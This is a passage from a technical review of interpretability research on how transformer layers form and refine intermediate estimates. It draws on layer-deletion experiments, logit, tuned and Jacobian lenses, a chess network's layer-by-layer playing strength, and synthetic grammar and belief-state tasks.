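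Deleting two layers together can help distinguish these explanations. In one *No Free Swap* (2026) experiment, layers 2 and 3 of a language model seemed the least important when tested one at a time. Removing layer 3 alone raised the model's prediction error by 5.3%, but removing both raised it by 63.2%. If the layers were only adding estimates to an average, the second deletion should have raised the error only slightly more than the first did. It seems more likely that each layer could partly compensate for the loss of the other.

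Later layers may also change what they add when an earlier layer is missing. *Is One Layer Enough?* calls this self-repair. When the researchers skipped a middle or late layer in their table models, the following layers recovered part of the loss, but they did not recover the loss from skipping an early layer.

Some of this apparent repair happens in undamaged models too. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that neighbouring layers partly cancel each other's contributions in five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma. The average cosine between the two contributions was about −0.2. When the researchers changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer adjusted its correction. If layer 10 adds 1 along some direction and layer 11 removes 0.3 of it, deleting layer 10 leaves layer 11 with nothing to correct. The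 residual stream then loses 0.7 instead of 1, which makes layer 10 look less important than it is.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) similarly argues that attention heads appear to repair damage because they already oppose one another in the intact model. But such opposition cannot fully explain why models tolerate deletion. Patrawala and colleagues found no systematic cancellation between neighbouring layers in GPT-2, yet GPT-2 tolerated deletion better than Pythia in experiments by Lad and colleagues.

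### Mathematics breaks first

When Sun and colleagues ran the middle layers in parallel, performance on most tasks declined gradually. The exception was GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that the model answers by writing out its working. In one problem about the cost of clothes, the altered model correctly set up 42 × 3 but gave the result as 142 instead of 126.

Gromov and colleagues saw a similar difference in Llama 2 70B. Its MMLU score stayed flat until they had removed a large share of its layers, but its scores on GSM8K and HellaSwag began to fall as soon as they removed any. In HellaSwag, a model picks the most plausible ending to a short passage.

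Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, removed 25% of the layers from several newer models and then tried to restore the models' abilities with more training.

| Model and test | Before removal | After removal | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 79.3% | 0.9% | 51.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, GSM8K | 89.4% | 2.1% | 65.2% |
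| Three models, simple arithmetic (average) | 72.5% | 29% | 51.1% |

The conditions for the GSM8K results were favourable, because each model was retrained on correct-style solutions that the original model had written to similar problems. More training may not be enough either. Minitron, a version of Llama 3.1 8B, was trained on about 94 billion tokens after half its layers were removed. Even after further fine-tuning, it scored 23.9% on GSM8K, about half the comparison model's score.

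Mathematics could plausibly suffer so much for two reasons. Small errors could build up over a long answer. For example, a model that gets each of 500 steps right 99.9% of the time will get all of them right only 61% of the time. Alternatively, the removed layers could have performed a computation that the others cannot replace. The arithmetic test in the table separates these explanations because it uses questions such as "What is (7 + 5) − 6?" and checks only the first token of the answer. Accuracy still fell by more than half, so removing the layers damaged the computation itself. Gromov and colleagues found that MMLU scores stayed flat even when the model wrote out its reasoning before answering, which is further evidence that length alone is not the cause.

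Removing layers causes further problems when a model has to write a long answer. In *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2025) removed layers from Qwen3-8B, a model that can reason at length before it answers. Its MMLU score declined gradually, but its score on AIME, a mathematics competition, dropped sharply after they removed one layer and was near zero once they had removed 10% of the layers. With two or three layers missing, letting the model reason at greater length hardly improved its answers. The pruned models often got stuck in loops, repeating the same sentence or expressing doubt about the same step. Fine-tuning on 10,000 worked examples helped, but they still performed far worse than the original.

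An average score can therefore hide the loss of a whole ability. Shrestha and colleagues removed a quarter of the layers of Llama 3.1 8B and retrained it. The model kept nearly 90% of its original performance on multiple-choice tests, but only 63% on tasks where it had to write an answer. Similarly, a model might lose its latent estimate of one variable and still predict most tokens well, because most tokens do not depend on that variable. Researchers would have to run probes on the altered model to detect this loss.

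It is less clear whether mathematics depends on a few layers or many. *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training* (2025) removed one layer at a time from Qwen models and found that removing layer 23 did the most damage, followed by the layers near it. The same layers mattered before and after the models' later training stages. But in *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025), Llama 3.1 8B lost up to 6 percentage points on a multiple-choice mathematics test, with losses spread over its early and middle layers. A sharp drop at one layer suggests a specific computation, because under pure refinement the neighbouring layers could make up for much of the loss. Small losses across many layers fit refinement better, but they could also come from many different computations.

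### Effects on the current token and on later tokens

A test score shows only whether the final answer changed. Csordás and colleagues looked inside Llama 3.1 70B to see which layers use the work of earlier ones. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Run a prompt through the model and record the residual stream at every layer.
2. Run the same prompt again but skip one layer, s, so that layer s+1 receives the vector that entered layer s.
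3. For each later layer l, compare what it adds in the two runs. If Δ(l) is its contribution in the normal run and Δ′(l) its contribution in the altered run, the relative change is ‖Δ(l) − Δ′(l)‖ / ‖Δ(l)‖. A value of 0 means that skipping layer s had no effect on layer l.
4. Repeat this for every layer s, using ten GSM8K problems, and keep the largest change found at any token.

Skipping a layer in the first half of the network strongly changed what later layers added, while skipping one in the second half had a much smaller effect. Yet the layers in the second half were about as important as the others for the model's predictions, so they seem to compute something useful that other layers rarely build on.

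Csordás and colleagues describe the layers in the second half as refining the predicted probabilities. These layers depend only weakly on each other, which fits better with layers making separate contributions to the same prediction, as in an average, than with each layer correcting the remaining error. If every layer halved the remaining error, skipping one would double the error left for all the layers after it. Each of them would then add twice as much, a relative change of 1.

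A second version of the experiment measured the effect of skipping a layer on the current prediction separately from its effect on later ones. At each position, a model predicts the next token and also produces information that later positions can read through attention. Suppose a problem begins, "Anna has 3 boxes of 42 eggs". At the word "eggs", one layer might compute the total, 126, which the model will need several words later. Another layer might only raise the probability that the next word is "and". Skipping the layer that computes the total would affect later predictions, while skipping the other would affect only the current one.

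To measure how much each layer affects later tokens, the researchers skipped the layer at a chosen position in the text and at all earlier positions, then looked for changes only at the positions that followed. Layers in the second half had almost no effect on later tokens, except for a few layers near the very top of the network. So if this model forms an estimate at one token and uses it at later ones, both steps probably happen mostly in the first half of its layers.

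Keeping the largest change makes this result more convincing, because a strong effect on even one token would have shown up. Still, ten school mathematics problems are a small sample. The text was also the same in both runs, so the experiment leaves out one way late layers affect later tokens. When a model writes its own answer, the late layers help determine each word, which then becomes input to every later step.

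In a third version, Csordás and colleagues removed one layer's contribution from the input of each later layer separately, without letting the change spread further. This showed which layers use another layer's output directly. When they looked only at effects on later tokens, they found a few strongly linked pairs of layers, and the layers in a pair were not always close together.

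## Does an estimate improve steadily from layer to layer?

Deleting a layer shows how much the rest of a network depends on it, but it also disturbs the network. To test whether an estimate improves steadily, researchers can leave the network intact and follow one prediction from the first layer to the last. Each version should be a little closer to the final one if the layers refine the prediction, but earlier versions may give a different answer if a later layer replaces it.

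Most of these experiments track the model's output, such as the next word or chess move, because researchers can read it at every layer with the existing output head.

### When the logit lens misleads

For an intermediate vector h, the logit lens computes

softmax(W · norm(h))

where norm rescales the vector and W gives every token a score. In effect, the lens assumes that the remaining layers add nothing. But those layers may add roughly the same thing to every vector. Suppose that at layer 10 the head would give "the" a score of 4 and "Paris" a score of 2, and that later layers always lower the score of "the" by 3. The lens shows "the" at layer 10, although the vector already favours "Paris" once we allow for the usual change.

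The middle layers may also use different coordinates from the output. For example, a middle layer might represent "Paris" along a direction that the output head decodes as another word, and later layers might then move it to the right direction. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) compared the statistical structure of the vectors at different layers of Pythia 12B and found that it differed more between layers that were farther apart.

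These errors can be large. For most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens's average prediction differed from the average final prediction by 4 to 5 bits. By the same measure, the outputs of the smallest and largest Pythia models that Belrose and colleagues compared differ by only 0.0068 bits. In more than half the layers of two other models, BLOOM and OPT 125M, the lens often just returned the input token.

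Their solution, the tuned lens, adds a correction for each layer:

softmax(W · norm(Ah + b))

The matrix A converts the layer's coordinates into those of the output head, and the vector b stands in for what the later layers add on average. Belrose and colleagues kept the model fixed and trained A and b to make the lens's prediction match the model's final one as closely as possible. With this correction, next-token predictions tended to improve smoothly from one layer to the next.

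The tuned lens also seems to rely on features that the model uses. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, Belrose and colleagues found the directions that most affected the lens, then erased each one from the model's activations. Directions that had larger effects on the lens usually had larger effects on the model too (a rank correlation of 0.89).

But a smooth curve is weak evidence that individual predictions improve smoothly. If 24 tokens each jumped from a wrong prediction to the right one at a different layer of a 24-layer model, their average would still improve steadily. Training also pushes the tuned lens to agree with the final answer. Suppose a middle layer represents "France" but not yet "Paris". Because the two words often occur together, the tuned lens may learn to translate "France" into "Paris" and hide the intermediate step. *Understanding AI from the Inside* warns that the tuned lens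 skips such steps more than the logit lens does.

The Jacobian lens, from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), corrects for changes in coordinates between layers without training on the final answer. It measures how a small change to a layer's vector would change the final vectors at the same position and later ones, then averages this effect over 1,000 texts. When researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and "introspect deeply", the readout from the middle layers included words such as "thoughts", "consciousness" and "halfway". It switched to the next token only in the last few layers, so the middle layers evidently held more than a rough version of the next word.

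The layer at which a concept first appears also depends on the lens. *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* (2026) describes a variant of the Jacobian lens that reduces errors built up over many layers. At the word "sushi" in a question about the capital of the country where sushi originated, the original lens first showed "Japan" at layer 14, and the variant at layer 2. A difference of 12 layers between two models would therefore mean little if researchers had used a different lens on each.

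### A change near the middle of Llama 3.1 70B

Csordás and colleagues also measured the size of each layer's contribution, which requires no lens. They divided the length of what a layer adds by the length of the vector it receives:

‖h(l+1) − h(l)‖ / ‖h(l)‖

This ratio would tend to fall even if every layer were equally important, because the residual stream grows as layers add to it. If the contributions all had length 1 and pointed in unrelated directions, the stream would have length √k after k layers. The next contribution would then be half as long as the stream after 4 layers, a quarter as long after 16 and an eighth as long after 64.

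Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers, did not follow this gradual curve. The ratio stayed fairly level in the first half of the network, dropped sharply near the middle, and rose again only in the last few layers.

The direction of the contributions changed at about the same place. Csordás and colleagues computed the cosine between what each layer adds and the stream it adds to. A positive cosine suggests that the layer strengthens existing features, a negative cosine suggests that it erases them, and a cosine near zero suggests that it writes something new. The cosine was near zero at the first layer, then mostly positive for a while, then mostly negative for the rest of the first half. It abruptly became positive near the middle.

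A layer can add new features even when its contribution has a positive cosine with the stream. If the stream is (10, 0) and a layer adds (0.5, 1), the cosine is 0.45, but 80% of the contribution's squared length lies along a new direction. The output head rescales the vector before using it, so a contribution exactly parallel to the stream would not change the prediction. To change it, the later layers must strengthen some features more than others or add new ones.

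The logit lens predictions also start to approach the final ones in the middle of the network, and their five most likely tokens begin to match the model's final five. On its own, this could mean only that the residual stream switches to the output's coordinates there. But measurements that don't use a lens change at about the same point, including the size and direction of the contributions and the effect of skipping a layer on later tokens. The second half of the network probably sharpens a prediction that has already begun to form. The first half, with its larger contributions and frequent erasing, looks less like the steady improvement of one estimate.

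### From common words to specific ones

In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) used the tuned lens to track the most likely next token through the layers of four language models, using Wikipedia passages cut off at random points. After the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, more than 75% of the top predictions were among the ten most common tokens, compared with about a third of the model's final predictions. About 80% of these early predictions differed from the final ones.

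Gupta and colleagues call this pattern "guess-then-refine", but the top token can change either because the model refines its estimate or because it replaces it. For example, over three layers, the probability of "the" might fall from 0.30 to 0.25 to 0.20 while that of "Paris" rises from 0.10 to 0.22 to 0.35. Both probabilities change gradually, but the top prediction switches to "Paris" at the third layer.

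The early predictions may also reflect missing information more than an estimate by the model. If a vector contained no information about the next word, a tuned lens would do best by predicting each token according to its overall frequency. Gupta and colleagues checked whether the lens favours common tokens because of how it learns. They trained a version in which "the" counted only a thousandth as much, and "the" was still the second most common prediction in the early layers. With the logit lens, rare tokens dominated instead, which they attribute to its failure to decode early layers. The early layers probably contain little about the next word beyond general frequency, so later layers have no specific estimate to correct.

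Some words become the top prediction at much earlier layers than others. In Pythia-6.9B, when the final prediction was a determiner such as "the", it first ranked top at around layer 5 on average. Nouns, verbs and adjectives first ranked top at about layer 20. An average over all tokens would therefore look gradual even if each word rose to the top rank abruptly.

On multiple-choice questions, the model seems to narrow down its answer in two steps. In roughly the first half of the network, the valid options (such as A, B, C and D) rise to the top of the ranking. The later layers then determine which option ranks first, and the leading option often changes along the way.

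Gupta and colleagues confirmed the two steps without a lens. They took the vector at the answer position from a question about whether a text was positive or negative, and copied it into the same layer while the model answered an MMLU question. The model still answered with a letter when they copied the vector at an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they copied it at a later one. The type of answer is therefore fixed before the particular answer.

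### Playing strength by layer in a chess network

Chess allows a stricter test, because a tournament can measure how good each layer's prediction is. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2026) studied a 15-layer network from Leela Chess Zero, the strongest neural chess engine. The network receives a board position and keeps one vector for each of the 64 squares. Its policy head gives every legal move a probability, and its value head predicts the result of the game.

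Sandmann and colleagues adapted the logit lens to this network by zeroing the contributions of all later layers while keeping their rescaling steps. They avoided the tuned lens because it is trained to reproduce the final output and would hide the disagreements they wanted to study. They then ran 400 games between every pair of layers, always playing the move to which the layer gave the highest probability. In the Elo system, a player rated 200 points above an opponent is expected to score about 76%.

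| Layers | Elo rating after each layer | Average gain per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Input, before any layer | 351 | |
| 0 to 5 | 609, 655, 730, 832, 908, 993 | 107 |
| 6 to 11 | 997, 1028, 1030, 1055, 1082, 1117 | 21 |
| 12 to 14 | 1356, 1670, 2268 | 384 |

Play improved from each layer to the next, but the last three layers produced 60% of the total gain, and the six middle layers added little.

The layers' rankings of the moves did not approach the final ranking steadily either. Sandmann and colleagues compared each layer's ranking with the final one in 10,000 positions from ordinary games, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. τ was negative in the early layers and stayed low until about layer 12, then rose sharply. The move probabilities were about equally spread out at every depth, so the layers were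 reordering the moves rather than gradually becoming more certain of one ranking.

In one puzzle, the right move is a knight sacrifice that leads to checkmate on the next turn.

| After layer | Most likely move | Its probability | Probability of the knight sacrifice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Queen captures a piece | 23% | 0.1% |
| 6 | Knight sacrifice | 27% | 27% |
| 9 | Queen gives check | 49% | 19% |
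| 12 | Rook moves up the board | 52% | 28% |
| 13 | Knight sacrifice | 49% | 49% |
| 14 | Knight sacrifice | 88% | 88% |

The correct move rises to first place, drops from it twice and finishes far ahead. The queen check loses the queen for nothing, so the change at layer 9 was away from a correct answer. In a small share of positions, though, the network's preferences settle within the first few layers.

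The middle layers can still be doing relevant computation while playing strength plateaus. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, had already found that the same network represents moves it has not yet played. They slightly altered a position so that the best first move changed, then copied the vector for one square from the altered position into a run on the original. At layer 10, copying the square where the player's move after that would land reduced the odds of the correct first move by an amount that would take its probability from 50% to 13%. The most influential of the remaining squares had a smaller average effect, equivalent to a fall from 50% to 37%.

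At layer 12, an attention head carries information from that square back to the square where the first move lands. The policy head scores a move using only the vectors at its start and end squares, so it cannot use the information until it reaches one of them. This may partly explain why playing strength hardly rises before layer 12 and then jumps. The lens measures how good a move the output head could choose at each layer, and the quality of that move may lag well behind what the network has already computed.

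### Right moves that the output loses

Sandmann and colleagues found many puzzles, which they call forgotten, where a middle layer preferred the right move but the final layer did not. They took puzzles from a large public collection and kept only those that a weaker network could not solve. This left 23,601 puzzles that the full network solved and 8,648 that it had forgotten.

In 87% of the forgotten puzzles, the correct line of play involved a sacrifice. The top move in the final output was usually a quiet one, with no check or capture. The change tended to come very late, and in 63% of cases the correct move still ranked first after the last layer's attention step, so the feed-forward step that followed must have displaced it.

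The network still looked ahead in these positions. When Sandmann and colleagues repeated Jenner and colleagues' experiments, the square of the player's next move was again unusually important. Probes identified that move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles.

Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the late layers favour safe play too strongly. To test this, they took scores for features such as king safety from an older chess program and calculated how much each layer's policy would change them on average. If a policy gives 70% probability to a move that improves safety by 20 points and 30% to one that worsens it by 10, the average change in safety is 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 10 = 11. The late layers did put more weight on safety and less on attack.

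They then intervened at layer 13, just before the last layer. They found the direction g along which a change to the activations most increased the final policy's preference for reducing the opponent's threats, and moved the vectors the opposite way:

h′ = h − 0.5 × (average length of h) × g/‖g‖

This recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the network solved 519 more and failed 129 that it had solved before.

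The intervention shows that a preference for safety can suppress the right move, but it probably does more than restore lost answers, because it also solved 34% of the puzzles in the general set that no layer had solved before. Puzzles reward sacrifices much more often than ordinary games do, so almost any push toward aggressive play may help. The last layer adds about 600 Elo points in normal games, so it isn't harmful overall. It seems to apply a rule that is usually right but fails in unusual positions. The researchers found the same pattern of forgetting in every Leela network they tested, including ones with 10 layers.

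### An estimate of the world and a choice of output

The second half of Llama 3.1 70B fits convergence to one value fairly well, because its layers make smaller changes, mostly along existing directions, and its predictions approach the final one. The chess rankings fit replacement better, because the order of the moves stays far from the final order until the late layers and a correct move can lose its lead. The early layers' predictions of common words fit neither description well, since those layers seem to have little specific information to refine or replace.

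But all of these results concern the choice of output, which can change while the network's estimate of the world stays the same. In 97% of the forgotten puzzles, Leela's value head gave the player a better chance of winning after the right move than after the move the network chose, though this comparison required running the network again on each resulting position.

Language models can show a similar split. Belrose and colleagues gave three models prompts containing worked examples with the wrong labels. When they decoded the correct answer with the tuned lens, accuracy peaked at an early layer and fell to chance by the final layer. The late layers may be following the pattern in the prompt without changing what the model has worked out about the text. On family-relation puzzles, language models can also reach the correct answer and then lose it in their late layers.

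Researchers have to probe a network directly to see how its estimate of the world develops. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) trained probes on a version of the same Leela network to predict where future moves in the best line of play would land. The probes' accuracy rose through the layers, without the long delay seen in the move rankings, then dropped sharply at the last layer. Cruz suggests that the output heads rely mainly on the immediate move and no longer need the later ones. The network seems to build this information gradually and then partly discard it, so a monitor that reads only the last layer could miss it.

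## When the correct inference is known, how do extra layers carry it out?

A chess network's playing strength at each layer shows how good its preferred moves are, but not which intermediate results it should have computed first. If researchers instead generate training data from rules they chose, they can calculate the best possible prediction and every intermediate result exactly, then look for those results in the layers of a trained network.

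### Belief propagation on a small tree

Suppose each sentence in an artificial language has four tokens, generated from two hidden symbols. Each symbol is either P or Q and produces two tokens. P produces "a b" or "a c" with equal probability, and Q produces "a d" or "b d". The first symbol is equally likely to be P or Q, and the second matches it 75% of the time. We have seen "a c a" and want to predict the fourth token.

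1. Only P can produce "a c", so the first hidden symbol is P.
2. The second hidden symbol is therefore P with probability 0.75 and Q with probability 0.25.
3. The third token is "a", which leaves three possible pairs: "a b" and "a c" from P, and "a d" from Q. Each hidden symbol chooses each of its pairs half the time, so the weights of the three pairs are 0.375, 0.375 and 0.125. Dividing by their sum gives a 43% chance of "b", 43% of "c" and 14% of "d".

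This method is called belief propagation, and on a tree it gives the exact answer. The first step passes information up from the tokens to a hidden symbol, and the other two pass it back down. If all of a symbol's rules are equally likely, the upward belief in a hidden symbol h is

u(h) = Σ u(x) u(y), summed over all pairs (x, y) that h can produce

For a token we have already seen, u is 1 for the correct value and 0 for the others. The downward belief in the second member of a pair, y, is

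d(y) = Σ d(h) u(x), summed over all h and x for which h can produce (x, y)

After each step, we rescale the beliefs so that they add up to 1.

Each step needs the result of the one before it, so a taller tree takes more steps in a row. A tree with L levels of rules takes L − 1 steps up and L steps down, or 2L − 1 in total. The example has two levels and takes three steps, while a tree with four levels takes seven.

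### A network with one step per layer

In *A Theory of Platonic Representations in Language Models*, Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for these steps in trained transformers. They generated 16-token sentences from trees with four levels of rules. Each level had 16 symbols, each symbol could produce four different pairs, and no two symbols could produce the same pair. The researchers wanted to explain why a sentence and its translation have similar activations in the middle layers of multilingual models, so they created two languages that shared the upper levels of rules but not the lower ones.

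The analysis starts with a theoretical network of seven layers, one for each step of belief propagation. The first three layers add the upward beliefs to the vector, one level of the tree at a time. The last four compute the downward beliefs, ending with the probabilities for the next token. After the network uses an upward belief, that belief shrinks by half at each layer.

Doshi and colleagues then trained ordinary eight-layer transformers to predict the next token, and used linear regression to predict each layer of the theoretical network from each layer of a trained one. The regressions accurately predicted the beliefs that the trained layers should hold according to the theory. The match was better when the theoretical network let beliefs fade after use than when it deleted them at once. This makes sense because information stays in the residual stream until a layer removes it.

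### More layers than steps

Doshi and colleagues trained transformers of different depths on the same data. In those with seven or more layers, the pattern across layers kept its general shape and spread over the whole network. The researchers conclude that transformers "stretch" the same computation over the layers they have. If so, the most abstract symbols, which the theoretical network reaches near its middle, would appear around layer 4 of an eight-layer network and layer 8 of a 16-layer one.

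They compared how similar the activations for the two languages were across layers. For each sentence, they found the sentence with the closest activations in one language, then checked how it ranked among the neighbours in the other language. The score is 0 if the closest neighbours always match and about 1 if the two sets of activations are unrelated. Similarity was low near the input, where the network processes the tokens of one language, highest in the middle, and low again near the output.

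This is only indirect evidence about individual estimates, because the score combines all the hidden symbols and averages over all the tokens in a sentence. Suppose a 16-layer network computed every upward belief by layer 4, left those beliefs unchanged until layer 12, and then began computing the downward ones. Similarity would still be highest in the middle, even though the upward estimates had formed at the same layer as in an eight-layer network. Doshi and colleagues trained probes for individual hidden symbols, but used them to compare languages, not networks of different depths.

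The training data also affected where the estimates formed. In the main experiments, about 10% of the lower branches in each sentence came from the other language. When no training sentence mixed the two languages, similarity peaked just before the last layer instead of in the middle. Doshi and colleagues attribute this to a shortcut that is available when every tree has the same shape. The last layer can then combine all the upward beliefs at once, which reduces the number of steps from 2L − 1 to L + 1. When the trees varied in shape, the peak returned to the middle layers. Two networks with the same number of layers can therefore form their most abstract estimates at different depths because they learned from different text.

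### Following individual hidden symbols

Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026), in *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, trained a five-layer transformer on 32-token sentences from trees with five levels of rules. To measure each hidden symbol separately, they expressed the activations at each layer and position as a sum of contributions from all 63 symbols in the tree, including the tokens. Unlike an ordinary probe, this method does not count a parent symbol as present merely because the activations contain one of its children.

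The table shows how much of the variance in the activations comes from a hidden symbol at the position of its last token.

| After layer | Symbol above tokens 1–2 | Symbol above tokens 1–4 | Symbol above tokens 1–8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 100% | 99% | 3% |
| 3 | 100% | 99% | 83% |
| 4 | 100% | 99% | 83% |
| 5 | 100% | 99% | 84% |

Each of these estimates forms almost entirely at one layer, and each layer builds on the previous layer's result. If a network refined all its estimates together, the three columns would rise gradually at the same time.

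Higher in the tree, the steps are less distinct. Layer 3 contains a partial estimate of the symbol above the first 16 tokens before all 16 have appeared. After layer 4, that symbol accounts for only 7.5% of the variance at position 16. The last layer mostly prepares the output. At position 31, the upcoming token accounts for 31% of the variance and the current one for 7%.

Belief propagation on a five-level tree takes nine steps, or six with the shortcut. This network has only five layers, yet its predictions were within 0.007 nats of the best possible at every position (a nat is about 1.44 bits). A transformer layer can evidently do the work of more than one step, so a network can have fewer layers than the algorithm has steps. The results come from one grammar and one training run, but they agree with *How transformers learn structured data* (2024), in which networks with as many layers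 as tree levels appeared to combine tokens over larger and larger blocks.

### How many layers a computation needs

Complexity theory can say more about the minimum. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, considered graph connectivity, the problem of deciding whether a path connects two points in a network of points and links. If a widely believed conjecture is true, a transformer with a fixed number of layers cannot solve this problem for graphs of every size. But the number of layers can grow very slowly. They proved that for any d, some transformer with d layers solves the problem for every graph with up to

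2^((d − 20)/2)

points. A 40-layer transformer can therefore handle 1,024 points, and a 42-layer one 2,048.

Two extra layers are enough to double the size of the graph a network can handle, because the network can combine shorter paths into longer ones. Once it has computed which points lie within four links of each other, it can join two such paths to find the points within eight links, then 16, and so on. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024) also shows that the required depth grows only with the logarithm of the graph's size. Networks that can pass information only along the graph's links need far more layers.

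The same idea applies to tracking a changing situation, such as following a ball under a row of cups as someone repeatedly swaps them. A network could process one swap per layer, or it could combine neighbouring swaps into pairs, pairs into groups of four, and so on, which would take about ten rounds for 1,000 swaps. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, describe a language model algorithm of this kind and a second one that splits the task in two. The second algorithm first works out whether the total number of swaps is even or odd, which takes a fixed number of layers however long the sequence is. It then combines groups of swaps to find the rest of the answer. A longer sequence therefore delays only the second part of the estimate.

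The minimum number of layers also depends on width, the length of the model's vectors. *Depth-Width tradeoffs in Algorithmic Reasoning of Graph Tasks with Transformers* (2025) ranks graph problems by how wide a transformer of constant depth must be to solve them. A model that is both deeper and wider may therefore need fewer of its layers for the same task.

These results show when a network has too few layers, but not whether training spreads the computation over more layers than the minimum. A network that spreads it out and one that finishes early could predict equally well, so distinguishing them requires measurements of their layers.

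### When every layer matters

A network with few spare layers should be much more sensitive to losing one than the large language models that keep most of their accuracy after a deletion. Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, found this in a task where they knew the correct probabilities exactly. They assigned each of 20 inputs to a different output at random, showed the network some of the pairs, and asked it to predict the output for a new input. There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible assignments, far too many to memorise. Before the kth pair, 21 − k outputs remain equally likely, so the correct uncertainty is

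log₂(21 − k) bits

For example, after 16 pairs, four outputs remain and the uncertainty is 2 bits. The uncertainty of a six-layer transformer differed from the correct value by 0.003 bits on average. Removing any single layer increased this error more than tenfold.

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that each layer makes a contribution that the others cannot replace. A calculation supports this conclusion. A network without attention barely learned the task and had an error of 1.85 bits. If six layers reduced that error to 0.003 bits, each by the same factor, that factor would be about 2.9. Losing one layer would then multiply the error by about 2.9, well short of ten.

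Some of the damage may come from giving the remaining layers inputs they never received in training. The measurement is also unusually strict, since a tenfold increase from 0.003 bits reaches only 0.03 bits. Most layer-removal experiments count right and wrong answers and could miss such a change.

Whether a layer seems necessary can also depend on input length. In a second task, a nine-layer transformer tracked a hidden state that changed randomly over time. Agarwal and colleagues compared it with a version they trained without attention in its last two layers.

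| Length of sequence | Error of the full network | Error without attention in the last two layers |
|---|---|---|
| 20 (as in training) | 0.000075 bits | 0.0016 bits |
| 30 | 0.013 bits | 0.56 bits |
| 50 | 0.029 bits | 1.79 bits |

Without attention in the last two layers, the network's error is tiny on sequences of 20 steps, but the network fails on longer ones. Testing only on short sequences can therefore make layers seem unnecessary when the same network needs them for harder inputs.

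### Estimates that stay in the first layer

In Huang and Wang (2026), *Emergent Latent-State Computation under Stochastic Volatility*, the latent variable formed too early for extra depth to make much difference. Volatility is how widely the price of an asset tends to move. Huang and Wang simulated the returns of six assets as

r = exp(h/2) × ε

where ε is random noise and h is the logarithm of the variance, which the network never sees. A small transformer received the last 21 returns of each asset and predicted the square of the next one. To predict well, it had to estimate the next value of h.

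When the volatility followed a slow cycle of 365 time steps, the estimate formed before the first attention layer. The network multiplied the returns by a learned matrix and rescaled the result to length 1. After the rescaling, a linear probe explained about 90% of the variation in h, compared with almost none before it. Removing the probe's direction at this point hurt the forecasts more than removing it later, so the rest of the network evidently relied on the estimate.

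With faster cycles of 30 or 90 steps, the estimate improved substantially in the feed-forward part of a one-layer network, so these cycles better test the effect of adding depth. In a two-layer network, the main gains still came in or before the first layer, and the second added little. If the estimate had kept its relative depth, the improvement would have moved to the second layer. This fits a fixed layer index better, although one extra layer is a small change in depth.

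The results may differ from those of the grammar experiments because the tasks require different numbers of dependent steps. The transformers that Doshi and colleagues studied had to pass information through several levels of a tree, while one layer was enough for the volatility estimate. No one has yet tested this explanation by training networks of many depths on both kinds of task, so how researchers measured the two estimates could also account for some of the difference.

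### An estimate spread across layers

It can also be misleading to look for a single formation layer. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained small transformers on sequences from processes with a few hidden states. An observer who knows the rules can assign a probability to each state and update these probabilities after every token. If η is the current list of probabilities, called the belief state, and T(x) contains the probabilities of producing token x and moving from each state to each other state, the new belief state is

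η′ = ηT(x) / sum of the entries of ηT(x)

With three hidden states, each belief state is a point in a triangle. For one process, these points form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. Using linear regression, Shai and colleagues found nearly the same pattern in the last layer of the network, which they had trained only to predict the next token.

A second process produced bits in groups of three: two random bits, then a 1 if those two differed and a 0 if they matched. The second bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the first bit was, but the network still has to remember the first bit because it affects the third. Shai and colleagues could not recover the belief states well from any single layer, only from the activations of all the layers joined together. The distances between the recovered belief states closely matched the correct distances (R² = 0.95),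 while differences in the next-token probabilities explained them much less well (R² = 0.31).

A probe trained on one layer of this network could therefore miss the estimate. The same could happen in a deeper network if it spread over several layers an estimate that a shallower network held in one. Shai and colleagues also point to a hand-built network that solves the second task perfectly without representing the belief states linearly, so even a linear probe on all the layers can miss an estimate. Their experiments show that the belief states are present but do not test how the layers update them.

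### From small models to language models

We do not know the correct intermediate results for a language model or how many layers they require. A 40-layer model may have many more layers than it needs to identify the subject of a sentence, but too few to follow a long chain of events. It could spread one computation over many layers while finishing another in the early layers, and an average over all tokens would hide the difference.

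The synthetic networks are also much simpler. Shai and colleagues used processes with three to five hidden states and two or three kinds of token. They expect that in natural language, the probabilities of every possible hidden state would not fit in the residual stream, so a language model would have to compress them. A compressed estimate might form in a different order from an exact one.

Most of these networks were also trained until their predictions were close to the best possible, a point language models may never reach. In the experiments by Doshi and colleagues, networks with too little training data learned only the lower levels of the grammar, so they had fewer steps to perform and more spare layers. If a larger language model trained on more text uses more of its layers, it may be because it has learned more rules rather than because it divides the same computation differently.

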